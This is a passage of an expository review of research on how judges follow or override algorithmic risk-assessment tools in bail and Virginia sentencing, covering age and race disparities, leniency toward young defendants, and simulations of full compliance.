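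Anwar and colleagues conclude that if judges who seldom follow release recommendations followed them more often, courts could release more people and reduce racial disparities in detention without harming public safety. The mid-Atlantic results mostly support this, because they also suggest that when judges override the algorithm to be harsher, they often detain people who would have caused no trouble.

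The findings also suggest a possible drawback to limiting overrides, since any judges who outperform the algorithm could no longer act on what they know. About a third of the judges also had a smaller gap in release rates than the algorithm did between white and non-white defendants with the same misconduct risk. The high-skill judges tended to have smaller gaps, so following the algorithm more closely could widen disparities in their courtrooms.

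Angelova and colleagues warn that their estimates for individual judges are generally too imprecise to reliably identify those who override the algorithm badly. A court that wanted to restrict overrides only for those judges could not rely on override rates instead, because how often a judge overrode the algorithm did not significantly predict skill.

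## Age and leniency in Virginia sentencing

Sentencing judges, unlike the bail judges in the mid-Atlantic city, can weigh blame as well as risk. In *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, Stevenson and Doleac (2024) studied a sentencing tool in Virginia and found that judges departed from it in ways that suggest they had aims besides preventing crime, most clearly for young defendants.

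### A tool for diverting low-risk people

In 1994 Virginia abolished parole and lengthened sentences for violent crime. To free prison beds, the state set a goal of diverting 25% of nonviolent offenders from jail or prison, and a new sentencing commission built a tool to identify the lowest-risk ones. According to *Judging Risk*, Virginia was the first state to make risk assessment part of its sentencing guidelines in this way. The commission piloted one version in six judicial circuits from 1997 and introduced a revised version statewide in July 2002.

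The working paper of the same title, Stevenson and Doleac (2019), describes the revised tool. The tool covers people convicted of drug, larceny or fraud offences who have no violent convictions and for whom the guidelines recommend jail or prison. It estimates their risk of a new felony conviction within three years of returning to the community. The score depends on the type of offence, any additional offences, sex, age, employment, marital status, recent arrests or confinement, prior felonies and prior adult incarcerations. Being under 30 adds 13 points, more than the 9 added for five or more prior incarcerations.

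If the total is below the cut-off, a ticked box on the cover sheet recommends "alternative punishment". This means probation or a shorter jail sentence for someone facing prison, and probation or another sentence without jail for someone facing jail. Above the cut-off, the box stays empty and the ordinary recommendation stands. A judge who ignores a ticked box still complies with the guidelines if the sentence is within the ordinary range.

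### How often judges followed the recommendation

Judges diverted 44% of the people the tool recommended for diversion and 16% of the others. The counts below are calculated from those percentages.

| | Judge: diverted | Judge: not diverted | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Tool: divert** | 1,735 | 2,208 | 3,943 |
| **Tool: no recommendation** | 1,216 | 6,382 | 7,598 |
| **Total** | 2,951 | 8,590 | 11,541 |

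If an empty box counts as advice not to divert, raw agreement is 70% and kappa is 0.30. Judges diverted fewer people than the tool recommended, but that accounts for only 992 of the 3,424 disagreements, and the rest are about whom to divert.

Prosecutors often negotiate the sentences attributed to judges here, because nearly nine in ten felony convictions in Virginia come from guilty pleas. The reasons for departures are also mostly unrecorded. *Offender Risk Assessment in Virginia* (Ostrom, Kleiman and colleagues, 2002), an evaluation of the pilot, found that judges gave no reason in nearly two-thirds of the cases where they rejected a recommendation to divert.

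### Who got shorter or longer sentences

In the online appendix to their article, Stevenson and Doleac (2023) look for patterns in the departures by comparing people with the same risk score, guidelines sentence and judge. The percentages below are converted from their regression results.

| Characteristic | Effect on the score | Sentence compared with similar people |
|---|---|---|
| Under 23 | Raises it | 23% shorter |
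| Unemployed | Raises it | 7% shorter |
| Female | Lowers it | 12% shorter |
| Married | Lowers it | 8% shorter |
| Black | Not used | 13% longer |

Judges went further in the tool's direction for women and married people, but against it for young and unemployed people. Age made the largest difference. With the score and guidelines sentence held fixed, people under 23 were also 6 to 7 percentage points more likely to be diverted, whether or not the tool recommended it.

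Holding the total score fixed makes the age result harder to interpret. A 20-year-old gets 13 points for his age, so if he has the same total as a 45-year-old, he must have 13 fewer points from everything else, which often means a shorter record. A judge who looked only at the record would therefore seem to favour the young. The guidelines sentence also reflects the record, so holding it fixed removes some of this effect, but probably not all.

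The tool gives a 22-year-old and a 28-year-old the same 13 points. Comparing the sentences of people of those ages with identical records would show whether judges are more lenient with younger defendants or disregard the points for age.

### Youth as a risk and as an excuse

Risk tools give youth so much weight because young people reoffend more than older people with similar records. But courts have long treated youth as a reason for leniency. Young people's brains are still developing, they are more impulsive and easier for friends to influence, and many will grow out of crime. The same immaturity can make a person both more likely to reoffend and less to blame.

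Suppose a 20-year-old and a 45-year-old commit the same theft and have the same record. A judge sets the sentence in months by this invented rule:

sentence = 20 × blame + 40 × chance of a new felony conviction

Full blame counts as 1, and the judge gives the 20-year-old 0.6 because of his age.

| | 20-year-old | 45-year-old |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a new felony conviction | 30% | 15% |
| Months for risk | 12 | 6 |
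| Months for blame | 12 | 20 |
| Sentence | 24 | 26 |

A tool with a 20% cut-off would recommend diverting only the 45-year-old, but the judge gives him the longer sentence, even though the judge accepts both forecasts exactly. The tool and the judge can both be right about the two men's risk and still disagree about what to do with them.

### Did judges misjudge young people's risk?

Another judge might blame both men equally but wrongly believe that the 20-year-old has only a 10% chance of a new conviction. She would give him 20 + 4 = 24 months and the 45-year-old 26 months, the same sentences as before. Researchers can't distinguish a judge who blames young defendants less from one who underestimates their risk using court records alone.

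Stevenson and Doleac think simple error is unlikely to explain the leniency toward young defendants, given its long tradition. Interviews from the pilot support this view. Ostrom and colleagues report that judges and probation officers knew that young, unemployed, unmarried men reoffended at a high rate, but thought this group most needed the services that come with alternative punishments. This reason for leniency differs from the view that young people are less to blame, and it doesn't depend on underestimating their risk. Still, judges who know that a group is high-risk can underestimate the risk of an individual defendant in it.

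Researchers asked the Broward volunteers only for forecasts, and the volunteers gave age about as much weight as COMPAS did. This suggests that people treat youth as a sign of risk when they are not assigning blame, though the volunteers were not judges.

The tool may also have given too many points for youth, though a rough check gives no sign that the revised version's points for age were badly wrong. Ostrom and colleagues found that age did not significantly predict reoffending in the pilot, where follow-up averaged two years. If the revised tool gave too many points for youth, young people should have reoffended less than others with the same score. But just below the cut-off, 34% of people under 23 faced a new felony charge within three years, compared with 35% of people of all ages. The check is rough partly because judges had jailed fewer of the young people, which left them more time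 to reoffend.

Three kinds of evidence would help to separate leniency from error:

- Judges could write down a forecast before choosing a sentence, as custody officers did in Durham. In the example, the judge who excuses youth would write 30% for the 20-year-old, and the judge who underestimates his risk would write 10%.
- Researchers could give a random half of judges the actual reconviction rates by age. The judge who had underestimated the risk would raise the sentence from 24 months to 32, while the other would leave it unchanged.
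- Researchers could look at decisions where blame is legally irrelevant, such as some bail decisions. Leniency towards the young there would be harder to explain as a view about blame, although judges might still dislike jailing teenagers.

The tool's introduction was a weak version of the experiment in the second item. Afterwards, relative to older people, people under 23 became 4 percentage points more likely to be incarcerated and their sentences rose by about 12%. Some judges may have learned that young people were riskier than they had thought. But the worksheets gave no reoffending rates, so a judge who underestimated the risk would have learned little from an empty box. The remaining leniency therefore doesn't prove that judges were pursuing another aim.

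Stevenson and Doleac argue that the New York bail research may have counted some deliberate leniency towards young defendants as error. This is a fair concern about comparisons that rank everyone by risk, but it applies less to Rambachan's test, because one version allowed for judges using a separate cut-off for defendants aged 25 or under.

### Race

Risk does not easily explain the longer sentences for Black defendants. Adding a control for a second risk score, which used race as a predictor, hardly changed the gap. Judges may have known of other differences between the cases that are not in the data.

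The tool itself also produced a racial disparity. Among defendants for whom the guidelines recommended prison, white defendants were 11 percentage points more likely to be rated low risk than Black defendants with the same recommended sentence. Prior incarceration, employment, sex and marital status contributed most to the difference in scores.

Even so, the racial gap in sentences did not detectably change statewide after Virginia introduced the tool, perhaps because judges had already been sentencing Black defendants more harshly. The estimate was too imprecise to rule out a 12% increase in Black defendants' sentences relative to white defendants'. Among the half of judges who seemed to respond most to the cut-off, Black defendants' relative sentences rose by about 17%, partly because these judges were more willing to be lenient with white defendants who had high scores. The size of this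 increase depended on how the researchers identified the responsive judges.

### What the tool changed

People just above and just below the cut-off have nearly the same risk, but only those below it get the recommendation. In the first two years, people just above it were 6 percentage points more likely to be incarcerated. Their sentences were about 1.75 months longer, compared with an average of 10.7 months. The recommendation therefore influenced sentences.

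To measure the overall effect, Stevenson and Doleac compared eligible people with other felony defendants before and after July 2002, using 64,675 cases. None of these changes is statistically significant at the usual 5% level:

| Outcome for eligible people | Estimated change |
|---|---|
| Share incarcerated | +1.0 percentage point |
| Sentence length | +4% |
| New felony conviction within three years of sentencing | +0.8 percentage points |

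The tool could only recommend leniency, but it did not reduce incarceration. Judges seem to have treated the lack of a leniency recommendation as a warning, although it was meant to leave the ordinary recommendation unchanged. Sentences rose by about 10% in the riskiest fifth of the risk range and fell by about 7% in the least risky fifth, both relative to the middle fifth.

Reoffending did not detectably fall, although moving jail time towards riskier people should have reduced it. When measured from release instead of sentencing, new felony convictions rose by a significant 1.6 percentage points, but new felony charges did not rise significantly. The working paper found no sign near the cut-off that jail cancelled out the benefit by making people more likely to offend. People just above the cut-off were 8 points less likely to face a new felony charge within three years than people just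 below it, presumably in part because more of them were locked up.

Stevenson and Doleac attribute the lack of improvement partly to leniency towards the young, which kept judges from acting on one of the tool's strongest predictors. The tool's poor predictive accuracy may matter as much. Its AUC was only 0.579, and a machine-learning model with more information reached only 0.591. The researchers point out that everyone in the group had committed a fairly similar offence, which makes it harder to tell them apart by risk.

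### A fading influence

The difference in sentences at the cut-off was largest in the first two years and mostly indistinguishable from zero after that. Judges diverted 45–50% of the people recommended for diversion in the early years and 35–40% later. The decline may be partly because the commission raised the cut-off by three points in July 2004 and so began recommending diversion for slightly riskier people.

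Judges may have paid attention to the tool at first because of training and novelty, or they may have tried it and not found it useful. In a later survey that the working paper cites, only half of Virginia judges said they always or almost always considered the results. One judge commented, "I also don't go to psychics." Dyevre and Shahvaroughi similarly conclude that such tools in general have so far had at most modest effects on bail and sentencing.

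### If judges had always followed the tool

The researchers also simulated full compliance, which required them to decide what sentence each person would have received. The tool doesn't specify how long a jail sentence should be when it replaces prison, or what to do with people above the cut-off, so the researchers tried four sets of assumptions in the appendix. The last two columns show the percentage-point change in the share of people incarcerated.

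| People below the cut-off | People above the cut-off | All eligible people | Under-23s relative to older people |
|---|---|---|---|
| No incarceration | Actual sentence | −19 | +12 |
| No incarceration, or 12 months in jail instead of prison | Actual sentence | −7 | +8 |
| No incarceration, or 12 months in jail instead of prison | Average for their score and guidelines sentence | +5 | +11 |
| No incarceration | Average for their score and guidelines sentence | −7 | +16 |

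The gap between younger and older people widens by at least 8 points under every assumption, compared with 4 points in reality. The effect on total incarceration is much less certain. The increase in the third row is probably an artefact of using averages, which results in some jail time for nearly everyone above the cut-off, including people who had received no jail time from judges.

The 2024 article describes longer sentences for young people as a drawback of strictly following the tool. The first row shows that the age gap in sentencing can widen even when nobody gets a longer sentence than the judge imposed. In that simulation, the gap widens because following the tool leads to leniency more often for older people than for young people.

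The effect on racial disparities also depends on the assumptions. The change in Black defendants' incarceration rate relative to white defendants' ranges from −2 to +3 points. Because of selective labels, the researchers did not simulate reoffending.
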